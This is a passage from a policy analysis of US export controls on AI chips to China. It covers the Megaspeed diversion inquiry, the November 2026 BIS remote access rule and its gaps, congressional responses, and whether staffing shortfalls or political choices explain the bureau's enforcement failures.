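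China could also make most of its own AI chips and still have very few. UBS expects domestic companies to supply nearly 90 percent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025, according to Hindustan Times. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's output in 2028 will be around 1 percent of Nvidia's if it has only Chinese memory. Both could be roughly right, because UBS's figure is a share of China's supply, which could itself be small. If China bought 100 foreign chips and made 900, it would be 90 percent self-sufficient with only 1,000 chips.

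## Megaspeed and the remote access rule, November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule to restrict Chinese companies' use of AI chips in foreign data centres. A week earlier a scandal had broken over Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that American officials suspected of passing Nvidia chips to Chinese users.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed's total assets rose about 90-fold between late 2023 and 2024, to almost $3 billion, and its revenue went from nothing to over $294 million, according to Singapore company records cited by AP. HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*, relaying Bloomberg's reporting, puts Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware at at least $4.6 billion by November 2025.

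These figures could mean that Megaspeed kept the servers in its own data centres and rented them out, even to Chinese customers, which most exporters would have considered legal at the time. They could also mean that it sent the servers on to China, which would have been smuggling. To tell which, investigators had to find out where the chips were.

In a joint statement on 17 November, Commerce and the Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce had opened its inquiry in 2024, after its monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean police made an on-site check and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

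The departments announced no charges against Megaspeed and did not mention the Entity List, as Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out. They said prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under Trump, but did not link any of them to Megaspeed.

Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" it had exported advanced chips to China, and in November 2026 that its business was lawful and complied with American export controls. It has hired an American law firm to count its chips and check its export procedures. The count could help its case, but the copied serial numbers in the Super Micro case are a reason for someone independent to inspect the hardware too.

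According to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*, the case drew attention largely because of Alice Huang's affair with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation), which led to his brief resignation in November. American officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, but Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had reached no conclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Beijing calls the accusation groundless.

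### The dispute between departments

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television on 13 November that Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months. "Commerce has the pen," he said (Lotz 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*).

This does not fully explain the delay, because Treasury, Defense and State could have outvoted Commerce. They hold three of the five seats on the End-User Review Committee when Treasury takes part. Perhaps none of them made a formal proposal, or they agreed to wait. Or Commerce, which chairs the committee and publishes its decisions, may not have completed the process. Bessent told his interviewer to ask Commerce.

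BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List ten days later, 17 months after inspecting the company. It also listed six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, all with the usual presumption of denial for license applications. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion and did not claim that any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), a blog post that quotes the rule. BIS did not have to wait for a criminal case because a significant risk is enough for a listing.

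The truce with Beijing may have caused part of the delay. Before Megaspeed, BIS had last added names to the list in October 2025, the month Trump and Xi met in Busan, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). BIS had also held off listing the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT. But a freeze that began in October doesn't explain why BIS did nothing in the four months after the June inspection.

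Nvidia's own ban may not have stopped Megaspeed from getting chips. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), an article on a conservative site, reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said Megaspeed kept buying chips after June 2025 and asked whether the ban had covered two related companies, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International. BIS had to name both in its November listing because its ownership test is suspended.

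Accounts of a pause in the inquiry also conflict. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited reports that Commerce had suspended it after hearing from Nvidia's top lawyer (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Tells Lutnick*, 2026). RedState, citing the New York Times, says the Justice Department asked the agents to pause, which could have been an ordinary handover to prosecutors. Commerce maintains that its agents followed procedure.

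House Democrats are asking whether the business interests of Cantor Fitzgerald influenced chip policy. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used to run the financial firm, and his sons run it now. No one has established any wrongdoing, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump Aide Lutnick Skips Public Hearing, Agrees To Testify Under Oath*.

### What the rule requires

The remote access rule took effect on 19 November. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes it as "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the National Security Council. An agency seldom credits its own regulation to another department, and WilmerHale reads the wording as evidence of the split over whether to issue the rule at all. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.)

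| Who is affected | When a licence is needed | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres abroad | They give companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country more than 12 million TPP of computing power | Systems that only recommend products or content |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Any advanced AI chip goes there | American-owned buyers, if the supplier reports monthly |
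| United Arab Emirates | Most advanced AI chips, with a presumption of approval | Buyers and users that BIS has approved |
| Foundries and packagers | They ship an advanced AI chip from a designer that is neither "approved" nor "authorised" | None for an unrecognised designer |

The data-centre control applies to the chips, so a supplier needs a licence if it knows they are going to such a data centre. BIS counts sites together if a physical or digital connection lets them work as one pool, so an operator could not stay under the limit by putting 400 H100s in each of two connected buildings.

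A supplier could also need a licence for indirect access, for example if a Japanese software company rented the chips to train a model for a Chinese bank. Holland & Knight reports that the same applies when a non-Chinese customer provides its models to a Chinese company.

Suppliers have to ask a data centre how it checks its customers, and whether anyone in China or another embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of those customers. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the restricted use, but a supplier may still accept a false answer.

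A data centre that starts providing restricted access must get authorisation, even for chips it already has, according to National Law Review (2026). Centres that were already providing it when the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS's ordinary procedure can take 90 days, not counting pauses for questions, so even an operator that applied on the first day might not have an answer in time. The Legal 500 lists what happens to such operators as an unanswered question about the rule.

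The five-country requirement closes the route that the Super Micro defendants allegedly used. In judging applications, BIS considers how good the country's export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement. For American-owned buyers, each monthly report must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, and the model and number of chips.

BIS also tightened the rules for chip designers, in response to cases like TSMC making dies for Huawei. For designers in Singapore, Malaysia and other countries that need chip licences, a statement from the foundry or packager about the finished chip is generally no longer enough. BIS must have approved or authorised the designer. Only designers based in Taiwan or in two groups of countries friendly to Washington can be "authorised". Holland & Knight notes that Israel is outside those groups, so Israeli designers that BIS has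 not already approved face immediate disruption.

### What 12 million TPP buys

An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the limit comes to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = 758 chips

An operator could rent Chinese companies up to 94 eight-chip servers without passing the limit. That many servers draw about a megawatt before cooling, which is small for an AI data centre. With Nvidia's Blackwell chips, at about 40,000 TPP each, the limit is 300 chips, or just over four of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

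A company could still train a large model with that much. On 758 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s, DeepSeek's final training run for V3 would have taken about five months instead of 57 days. But V3 dates from 2024, and the leading developers now train on far larger clusters.

The limit is far too low for the data centres that Chinese technology companies want. One example is A201, which is due to open in Malaysia in 2027 and is expected to supply a Chinese technology giant. Its operator is a client of Cantor Fitzgerald. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*, citing the New York Times, reports that A201 would hold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's most advanced servers. If the servers cost $300 million and a 72-chip Blackwell rack costs $4 million, A201 would hold 75 racks with a combined TPP of 216 million,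 or 18 times the limit. It would need a licence to supply even 6 percent of that to Chinese companies.

### Ways around it

The effective limit is lower because BIS also reinterpreted an older control. Since 2023 exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips sent "for" a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent. BIS now says this includes chips in a foreign data centre where such a company is the main remote user, with more than half the computing power. The table shows how both tests apply to a Japanese-owned data centre in Japan that rents H100s to one Chinese company.

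| H100s in the data centre | Rented to the Chinese company | TPP rented | Share of the centre | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 700 | 11.1 million | 70% | Yes, under the older control |
| 2,000 | 700 | 11.1 million | 35% | No |
| 2,000 | 800 | 12.7 million | 40% | Yes, under the new control |

The middle row shows how a Chinese company could get around the rule. It could rent 700 chips in each of several large data centres that have no links between them, and the rule doesn't appear to add these together. The company could not easily train one large model with its chips in different places, but it could run finished models for customers or carry out many smaller experiments.

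This would not make up for much of what Chinese companies stand to lose. They rent about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad, and would have to spread them across more than 1,300 unlinked sites to stay under the limit. Managing so many contracts would be expensive, and companies that tried it would be easy to notice.

The difficulty of proving violations is a more serious weakness. An inspector can check that a server is in Malaysia but can't tell who is using it by looking at it. The operator holds the rental records and has a commercial interest in keeping its customers. A Chinese company could also rent through a chain of resellers, each able to claim that it knew only the next customer. Usage logs and payment records would help investigators, but BIS would need the host country's help to get them.

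Ownership is also hard to verify. A start-up in Singapore with Chinese founders and a minority Chinese investor might pass the headquarters test while working closely with a company in Shenzhen. Suppliers must ask about ownership and control, but they will often have to rely on company records that name only nominees. Megaspeed began as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming company, according to HeadTopics, so its history would be a warning sign even if its present owners were not Chinese.

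The exemption for recommendation systems is also hard to enforce. These systems decide which products or videos to show a user, and are central to companies like ByteDance and Alibaba. BIS exempts them because it considers them less dangerous, and requires that the computing be used only for that purpose. But the same chips can run a language model when they would otherwise be idle, and BIS has no obvious way to detect this.

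The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. It therefore doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting those chips. This gap may be deliberate, since American investigators can obtain records far more easily at home than in Malaysia.

### The legal argument and the replies

BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that the EAR did not cover supplying computing power, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. WilmerHale notes that BIS had also supported a bill in Congress to give it authority over remote access, apparently believing it needed the legislation.

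BIS has a better case for new shipments than for chips a foreign company already owns, because it has long controlled goods according to how the buyer will use them, whereas renting out time on chips already owned involves no shipment. Operators may comply anyway, since they need BIS's permission to buy more chips. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts most BIS actions from the usual route for challenging regulations in court.

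The reinterpretation of the 2023 control has drawn the sharpest criticism. BIS says that the control always covered chips used mainly by a remote Chinese customer, and that companies that broke it should report themselves. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this as a retroactive ban, since the 2023 text did not mention renting. The criticism seems fair, because when BIS issued the 2023 rule, it asked cloud providers whether it should regulate their customers. It would have had little reason to ask if the rule already covered them. BIS's interpretation could still matter in cases like Megaspeed's, because it would let BIS allege a violation even if every chip had stayed in Southeast Asia.

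Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the rule. Their lawyers have mostly warned about the work of investigating customers' customers and asked how BIS will judge applications from data centres.

BIS has said it may punish host countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower status in its country groups, while better cooperation should make licences easier to get. Washington may be demanding more cooperation than it gave Singapore. Singapore's authorities held Alice Huang's passport for eight months while they sought American help in tracing servers, and two people familiar with the case described that help as limited, according to RedState.

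Beijing protested but kept its minerals ban suspended. It has a reason to tolerate the rule, since it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips.

### Congress

When asked on 13 November whether Congress needed to act on export controls, Bessent said the administration already had "all the authorities that we need", according to The Straits Times' *Bessent blames US Commerce Dept over lack of export controls*. Members of Congress from both parties have proposed new laws anyway.

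The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill would put remote access by foreigners directly under export control law. This would settle the doubt about BIS's authority, and the controls could extend to chips in American data centres. The bill was still a proposal when WilmerHale wrote about the rule in November.

Other bills deal with where the chips go. As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security Act would have required a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. This could expose smuggling but not renting, because a company in Beijing can rent a chip that is in Malaysia. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers priority. The Senate put it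 in a defence bill in 2025, but the final text left it out. BIS's H200 rule later included a similar condition.

Any bill that has not become law when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers. Many Republicans also want tighter controls, but Trump could veto a bill that limited his bargaining with Beijing.

Two House committees interviewed Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, the next day. Lawmakers said afterwards that Teter had contradicted Huang. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Nvidia probably had the controls of a company making video game chips, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

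On 3 December Huang testified in public to the Senate Banking Committee. He said he believed that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). A year earlier he had told Bloomberg that the company had found "no diversion". In his written testimony, he said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them, and that he had not thought Megaspeed was doing so (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He did not claim there that no customer had diverted chips.

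Huang also told senators that he learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024" but could not recall when he found out that Nvidia had stopped selling to it, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Nvidia has since created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, set up a board committee on export controls, and released software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. Trump criticised the senators' questioning and wrote that the inquiry should end if they found nothing.

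Lutnick has yet to testify. In mid-November he agreed to appear before the same committee on 10 December, according to CBS News' *Lutnick agrees to testify as Bessent blames him* (2026). On 1 December Republican Senator John Kennedy said that he would vote to subpoena Lutnick, who he said had backed out, according to Business Standard's *US Commerce Secretary faces Senate subpoena threat over Nvidia chip exports*. Lutnick then offered a sworn closed-door interview. On 3 December the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) announced that he would testify voluntarily at a public hearing on 17 December. The committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear.

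## Administrative capacity as a national security matter

BIS inspected Megaspeed in June 2025 but did not put it on the Entity List until November 2026. Bessent blamed the Commerce Department for the delay. Researchers and officials from both parties attribute such delays more generally to BIS being too small for its job. They argue that administrative capacity, meaning the staff, expertise, data, money and procedures a state needs to carry out its rules, is part of national security.

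### The argument and its makers

The argument goes like this:

1. American security now depends partly on denying certain goods to China, Russia and other adversaries.
2. The government denies those goods by licensing exports, listing dangerous buyers and inspecting shipments.
3. This work needs engineers, investigators, good data and officers stationed abroad.
4. The United States has too few of these.
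5. The shortage is therefore a weakness in the country's security, and Congress should fix it as it would fix a shortage of weapons.

Farrell and Newman argued in 2019 that controlling a hub gives a state power only if it also has suitable laws and agencies. Their 2023 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The New Economic Security State*, applied this to Washington, arguing that the government now uses economic coercion constantly but lacks the information and planning to do so well. The affiliates rule of September 2025 is a later example, since China responded to it with rare-earth controls within days and Washington suspended it about a month later.

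Edward Fishman, a former State Department sanctions official, provides much of the history in his book *Chokepoints* (2025). He follows the small groups of officials who designed the American campaigns against Iran, Russia and Huawei, often inventing their methods as they went. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, made the case for administrative capacity by comparing her budget for export controls, about $200 million, to the cost of a few fighter jets.

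The most detailed official criticism came from the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which spent 2024 studying how American chips reached Russian weapons. In September its Democratic staff faulted four chipmakers (AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments) for doing too little to check where their distributors sold. In December the staff called BIS's enforcement inadequate. The bureau's budget, adjusted for inflation, had barely grown since 2010, and it had 11 export control officers worldwide. The staff said BIS relied too much on companies to police themselves, and recommended more funding for the bureau, larger fines and regular outside reviews of chipmakers' compliance.

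Few people in Washington dispute that BIS is small. Showing that its staff shortage weakens national security is harder, because the shortage matters only if more staff would have changed what happened. If BIS could have acted but its leaders chose not to, more staff would not have helped.

### Money and people

Reports of the Trump administration's cuts to the BIS budget began in spring 2025. On 2 April, Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* described the protests, nine days after the White House budget office withheld $20 million of emergency money, 10.5 percent of the bureau's budget. The Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the Senate Appropriations Committee jointly disputed the administration's right to accept only part of the emergency money Congress had approved.

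The administration then changed course and in May asked for a 59 percent increase for fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In June Kessler told House lawmakers that the money was a matter of national security in the AI race, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The House committee agreed to the full request, but the Senate committee offered only $20 million more than the year before, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025) and *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). The final figure was $235 million, 23 percent above the $191 million of 2025, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Bill Summary and Highlights*.

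| Fiscal year | Administration's request | House committee | Senate committee | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $303 million | $303 million | $211 million | $235 million |
| 2027 | $450 million | $450 million | $414 million | Not settled by 4 December 2026 |

The House Appropriations Committee approved its 2027 bill on 13 May by 32 votes to 28 (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill would nearly double BIS's funding while cutting the Commerce Department's overall budget by 8.8 percent (bill summary, *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own version on 12 November, which would give BIS $36 million less than the House bill (draft text, *Making appropriations for the Departments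 of Commerce and Justice*, 2026).

Both committees want to give BIS most or all of what it asked for, but BIS cannot count on the increase. In mid-November the Senate committee had not said when it would debate its bills, and a temporary funding law was due to expire on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Such laws usually keep agencies at about the previous year's funding.

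BIS was losing staff while its budget grew. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a reprint of a spring 2026 Bloomberg investigation, reports that the bureau had 101 fewer employees than in 2024, a 19 percent drop that implies a fall from about 530 people to 430. The unit that writes rules and reviews licences had lost nearly a fifth of its 218 staff, including at least 15 licensing officers. Ten of its 12 most senior posts had changed hands since the start of 2025. An office that worked with allies on export controls, including those on Russia, was empty.

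Former officials told CBS News in November that up to 50 skilled people had left BIS in 18 months, including its main experts on chips, Russia and diversion (*Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*). The officials were anonymous and some may have grievances, but public records support parts of their account. Matthew Borman, who had been with the department for more than 30 years, left in February 2025. His post as deputy head of licensing policy was vacant in November 2026, as were the equivalent post in enforcement and the post of chief of staff. Someone familiar with BIS's operations told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled employees who did not want to change how they worked.

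No one has established how many people BIS needs. GAO found in June 2025 that the bureau had not made a long-term workforce plan since 2016, although controls on China and Russia and new duties over firearms exports had added to its work. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025) reports that BIS told the auditors its budget was too unpredictable to plan beyond a year. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that his enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". Even a tenfold increase would mean about 3,000 people, but he asked for 669.

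### What the enforcement staff can cover

In an end-use check, an American official visits a foreign buyer to see whether the goods are at the location given in the paperwork. BIS completed 1,840 of these checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after the goods had shipped. Export control officers stationed abroad did 88 percent of them, or about 1,620, which would be nearly 150 each if there were still only the 11 officers the Senate staff had counted. CNAS noted in 2025 that one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, the region through which the Super Micro defendants allegedly sent their servers.

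The defendants in that scheme allegedly prepared replicas for the inspectors to see, so more visits alone would not have caught it. An officer with time to power up the machines, or an engineer who knew what to ask, would have had a better chance. The shortage is therefore partly a lack of expertise.

US investigators are also stretched. In his July testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), Kessler said his enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. Many of those cases have nothing to do with China or Russia. Of the first ten convictions listed in the annual report, three concerned guns or drones going to Mexico, one chemicals for China and one a machine tool for Russia. None involved chips. Ten cases are a small sample, but they show how much other work the same agents have.

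### Fines and the 2027 request

The administration's best evidence that enforcement has improved is the rise in penalties. BIS reports $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. Indictments rose from 112 to 162. The bureau also says it has stopped "rubber-stamping" licence applications. The Biden administration approved more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, mostly for sales to SMIC and Huawei, while BIS approved 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025.

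Almost all of the increase in civil penalties came from one case, in which Cadence, the design software company, paid $95 million for sales to a listed Chinese customer. Without it, that year's civil total would have been $13 million instead of $108 million, only slightly above the $10 million of 2024. Such cases also take years to build, so a year's total partly reflects work under earlier officials. The 2026 results are stronger evidence. Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million, the most the law allowed, for sending chipmaking equipment to a listed company, and a case against Bosch brought in $36 million.

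Large fines deter violations only if companies expect BIS to catch them. The law caps a civil penalty at twice the value of the transaction, or a fixed sum if that is greater. For a large sale, the most a dishonest seller can expect to pay is

expected penalty = chance of detection × 2 × value of the sale

A seller that makes a 30 percent profit on a $10 million sale gains $3 million. The table compares that gain with the expected penalty across the range of detection rates that Epoch AI assumed for chip smuggling.

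| Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Gain after expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2 million | $1 million |
| 25% | $5 million | Loss of $2 million |
| 80% | $16 million | Loss of $13 million |

The seller breaks even at 15 percent. The calculation leaves out prison sentences and the loss of export rights, which add to the deterrent, and settlements below the maximum, which weaken it. It still shows why investigators matter even when fines are already large.

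Kessler's request for 2027 is mostly for investigators. He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that enforcement resources were "spread too thin". He asked for enforcement funding to rise from $122 million to $301 million, for 370 more posts, and for 65 officials abroad instead of 25. Lutnick told appropriators in April that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The 290 agents he described would cost about $152 million a year, which penalties would have covered in 2025 but not in 2024. Fines are also an odd test of the agents' value, since agents who deterred violations would collect less.

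The request would give licensing only 38 posts, about one for every ten in enforcement. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* criticizes the budget for doing nothing to expand guidance and outreach for exporters. CSIS's *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) proposes steps to make compliance more manageable while BIS focuses on enforcement and engages less with industry. BIS did answer 35,516 phone and email inquiries in fiscal 2025, almost 5,000 more than the year before. But it has lost many specialists who can judge a chip design, and they are harder to replace than people who answer the phone.

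Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that had protested the 2025 cut, urged Congress to approve the whole increase.

### Why licences take longer

BIS's average time to process a licence application was 38 days in fiscal 2023, 60 in 2024 and 62 in 2025, so most of the slowdown happened before Trump returned to office. The number of applications processed fell from nearly 38,000 in 2023 to about 30,500 in 2025. Some of that decline had causes outside BIS's control. Companies filed 15 percent fewer applications in 2025 than in 2024, according to Bloomberg's source, and the government shut down for 43 days.

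Exporters describe much longer waits. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* surveyed trade compliance managers at 31 companies between January and March 2026. Of those who answered the question, 56 percent reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and only 22 percent reported averages within the 90-day legal limit. Most of the companies surveyed were large semiconductor firms, and firms with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. Kate Koren, one of the survey's authors, left BIS in January 2026.

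BIS's average and the companies' complaints can both be accurate. Suppose BIS decides 1,000 applications, 900 of them in 40 days and 100 in 260. The average is

(900 × 40 + 100 × 260) ÷ 1,000 = 62 days

although one applicant in ten waited more than eight months. If those 100 applications were still undecided at the end of the year, they would not count at all and the average would be 40 days. A bureau that set its hardest cases aside could therefore report a better figure.

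The surveys show signs that a policy of holding sensitive applications is causing delays, since a shortage of reviewers would slow most applications and not mainly the sensitive ones. Several companies told CSIS that applications for China seemed to stop at the final stage until BIS's leaders decided on a policy. The median wait was 210 days for companies that sold mainly to China and 135 days for the others, though there were only seven others. In August the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) found some members waiting one to two years. Most said that comparable licences used to take one to three months.

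Former and current employees blame Kessler for the backlog. They told WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026), an NPR report, that he screened every application because he feared a wrong decision. Bloomberg's sources said he had software that let him block any licence, and that his predecessors had rarely looked at individual cases. BIS decides about 30,500 applications a year, or 120 every working day. Spending five minutes on each would take Kessler ten hours a day. He probably looks closely at far fewer, but even a quick look at each one delays the routine cases. Bloomberg's source familiar with BIS's operations acknowledged tighter control from the top but denied that it had caused a backlog.

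A House bill, H.R. 8289, would require BIS to report every licence application pending for 90 days or more and the reason for the delay, according to Congress Docket, an unofficial bill tracker. It would also have GAO audit the review process. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* explains that Congress has already required yearly reports on end-use checks and on licence applications involving listed companies.

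### Whether the failure is one of will

The longest gap in Entity List additions since 2008 is the best evidence against the capacity argument. BIS added 142 organisations to the list in 2025, then none between 9 October 2025 and 23 November 2026. A bureau does not lose the ability to write these entries in a few weeks. The gap began in the month of the Busan truce and ended soon after Bessent complained publicly. BIS then listed seven companies at once, which suggests that their files were ready or nearly ready.

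Former officials describe the same pattern. One told CBS that enforcement officers had found suspicious activity at places in Southeast Asia where Nvidia chips had arrived, and that senior officials did nothing about it. In January 2026, the administration forced out the director of another BIS office, which deals with Chinese technology in American supply chains, and put her deputy on leave. That office had announced no new rules for a year despite progress on several investigations, according to *Trump Administration Pushes Out Key Officials Focused on China Tech Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Members of both parties pressed Kessler about the frozen list in July, according to Legis1 (2026), a legislative news service.

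Bessent's claim that the administration already has "all the authorities that we need" supports the same conclusion, but it concerns legal powers, not staff. It also somewhat overstates those powers, since in February David Peters, the head of export enforcement at Commerce, had asked Congress to double the time limit for bringing cases from five years to ten, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. Japan could not prosecute Toshiba Machine's main sales because a shorter limit had run out.

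Will and capacity affect each other, so the argument holds even though the objection is right about the past year. Specialists leave when their leaders ignore their findings, and leaders who distrust the staff make decisions themselves, which slows the work further. Capacity also takes far longer to restore than political will. A president can end a freeze on listings in a day, but BIS needs at least several years to replace someone who has spent 30 years licensing chips. If the government lets its experts go while it is bargaining with Beijing, it will not have them when the bargaining fails.

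The affiliates rule could soon test BIS's administrative capacity. If the rule returns on 10 January 2027, BIS will have to advise exporters on the ownership of thousands of Chinese companies and review the resulting applications. Bloomberg's sources said staff warned Kessler in 2025 that the rule would be hard to administer, though the person familiar with BIS's operations disputes that.

### Whether the controls are too broad

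Another reply to the capacity argument is to give BIS fewer applications to review, as Gates proposed in 2010. BIS approved 85 percent of the applications it processed in fiscal 2023, so most of its reviews did not stop a sale. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), an opinion piece in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that 82 percent of the companies in the US-China Business Council's August survey said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to fill the delayed order. If they are right, BIS is using scarce staff time on reviews that shift sales from American companies to their competitors.

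The companies have an obvious interest in saying so, and reviews can be useful even when BIS approves most applications. Applicants know that BIS will look, and reviewers can attach conditions or learn who is buying. But some controls surely do more harm than good.

Identifying controls that can safely be dropped also takes experts who know which foreign products are as good as the American ones and whether China can get them. In 2002, GAO found that Commerce had long neglected such studies of chipmaking equipment. Without them, officials tend to keep every control because removing the wrong one would be embarrassing.

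A narrow control can also create more licensing work than a broad one. The Russia rules cover a vast range of goods, but BIS refuses nearly all applications, so few companies apply and reviewers have little to decide. The H200 rule covers only a few chips, but officials must assess sales volumes, laboratory tests, remote users and the buyer's own customers for each application. The remote access rule of November 2026 adds similar reviews for data centres. Allowing sales to China under conditions therefore requires more licensing staff than refusing them, and the 2027 budget request provides few.

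### Allies and location checks

Allied governments can sometimes stop exports that no number of American inspectors could, as the Dutch government did when it let ASML's licence for China lapse. BIS acknowledges in its annual report that allied controls on chipmaking equipment and components still do not match American ones, but says several countries have promised in new trade agreements to align theirs.

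Cooperation with allies is an alternative to having more inspectors, but it also takes staff. American officials have to negotiate the allies' promises, explain the technical details and check that the allies keep them. Kendler and her colleagues did much of this before the controls on Russia. The BIS office that would now do this work had no staff in the spring of 2026.

Location checks built into chips, which CNAS has proposed, would save more labour, because BIS could check every chip sold instead of visiting a few buyers. For expensive processors that already connect to a network, these checks are probably better value than doubling the number of officers abroad.

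The method would not detect renting or cover chips already sold without it. No one could build it into the cheap components that Russia buys, some of which cost a few dollars and never connect to anything. Someone would also have to investigate each chip that failed the check or stopped responding.

### The failures sorted by cause

The table sorts the main failures of both campaigns by cause. "Missing staff" means BIS had the power to act but lacked people or expertise. "Missing authority" means BIS lacked clear legal power, or the power belonged to another government. "Political decision" means senior officials chose not to act. Several failures have more than one cause, and the table lists the main one first.

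| Failure | Cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia could sell the A800 to China for nearly a year | Missing staff | BIS chose a poor measure and was slow to replace it |
| TSMC made dies that ended up in Huawei's processors | Missing staff | The 2020 rules banned the trade, but BIS did not check foundries' customers |
| Smugglers moved servers through Southeast Asia | Missing staff, political decision | BIS had few officers there, and the administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule without a replacement |
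| Dutch and Japanese engineers could service advanced Chinese factories | Missing authority | Only their own governments could stop them |
| Russia bought Western parts through Hong Kong and other places | Missing authority, missing staff | BIS could list traders but could not police foreign ports |
| Chinese companies rented chips abroad | Missing authority, political decision | BIS had long advised that its rules did not cover renting |
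| Listed companies bought through subsidiaries after November 2025 | Political decision | Washington suspended the affiliates rule for the truce |
| BIS added no one to the Entity List for 13 months | Political decision | It had added 142 names in 2025 |
| Licences took longer in 2025 and 2026 | Political decision, missing staff | Leaders held or screened applications while reviewers left |

Some of these judgments are debatable. A larger staff might still have picked the wrong measure for the A800, since the people who wrote the 2022 rule were among the bureau's best. Renting is also a weaker example of missing authority than it seemed at the time, because BIS closed much of that gap without a new law on 16 November 2026, through a rule that Wiley's alert calls "long-awaited". BIS could probably have tried this earlier.

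Most of the failures that more staff might have prevented began before 2025, under a Biden administration that wanted strict controls but had too few people to run them. Political decisions explain more of the failures since then. Extra money in 2027 would mainly pay for investigators, who could find more smuggling but could not make the leaders at Commerce act on what they found.
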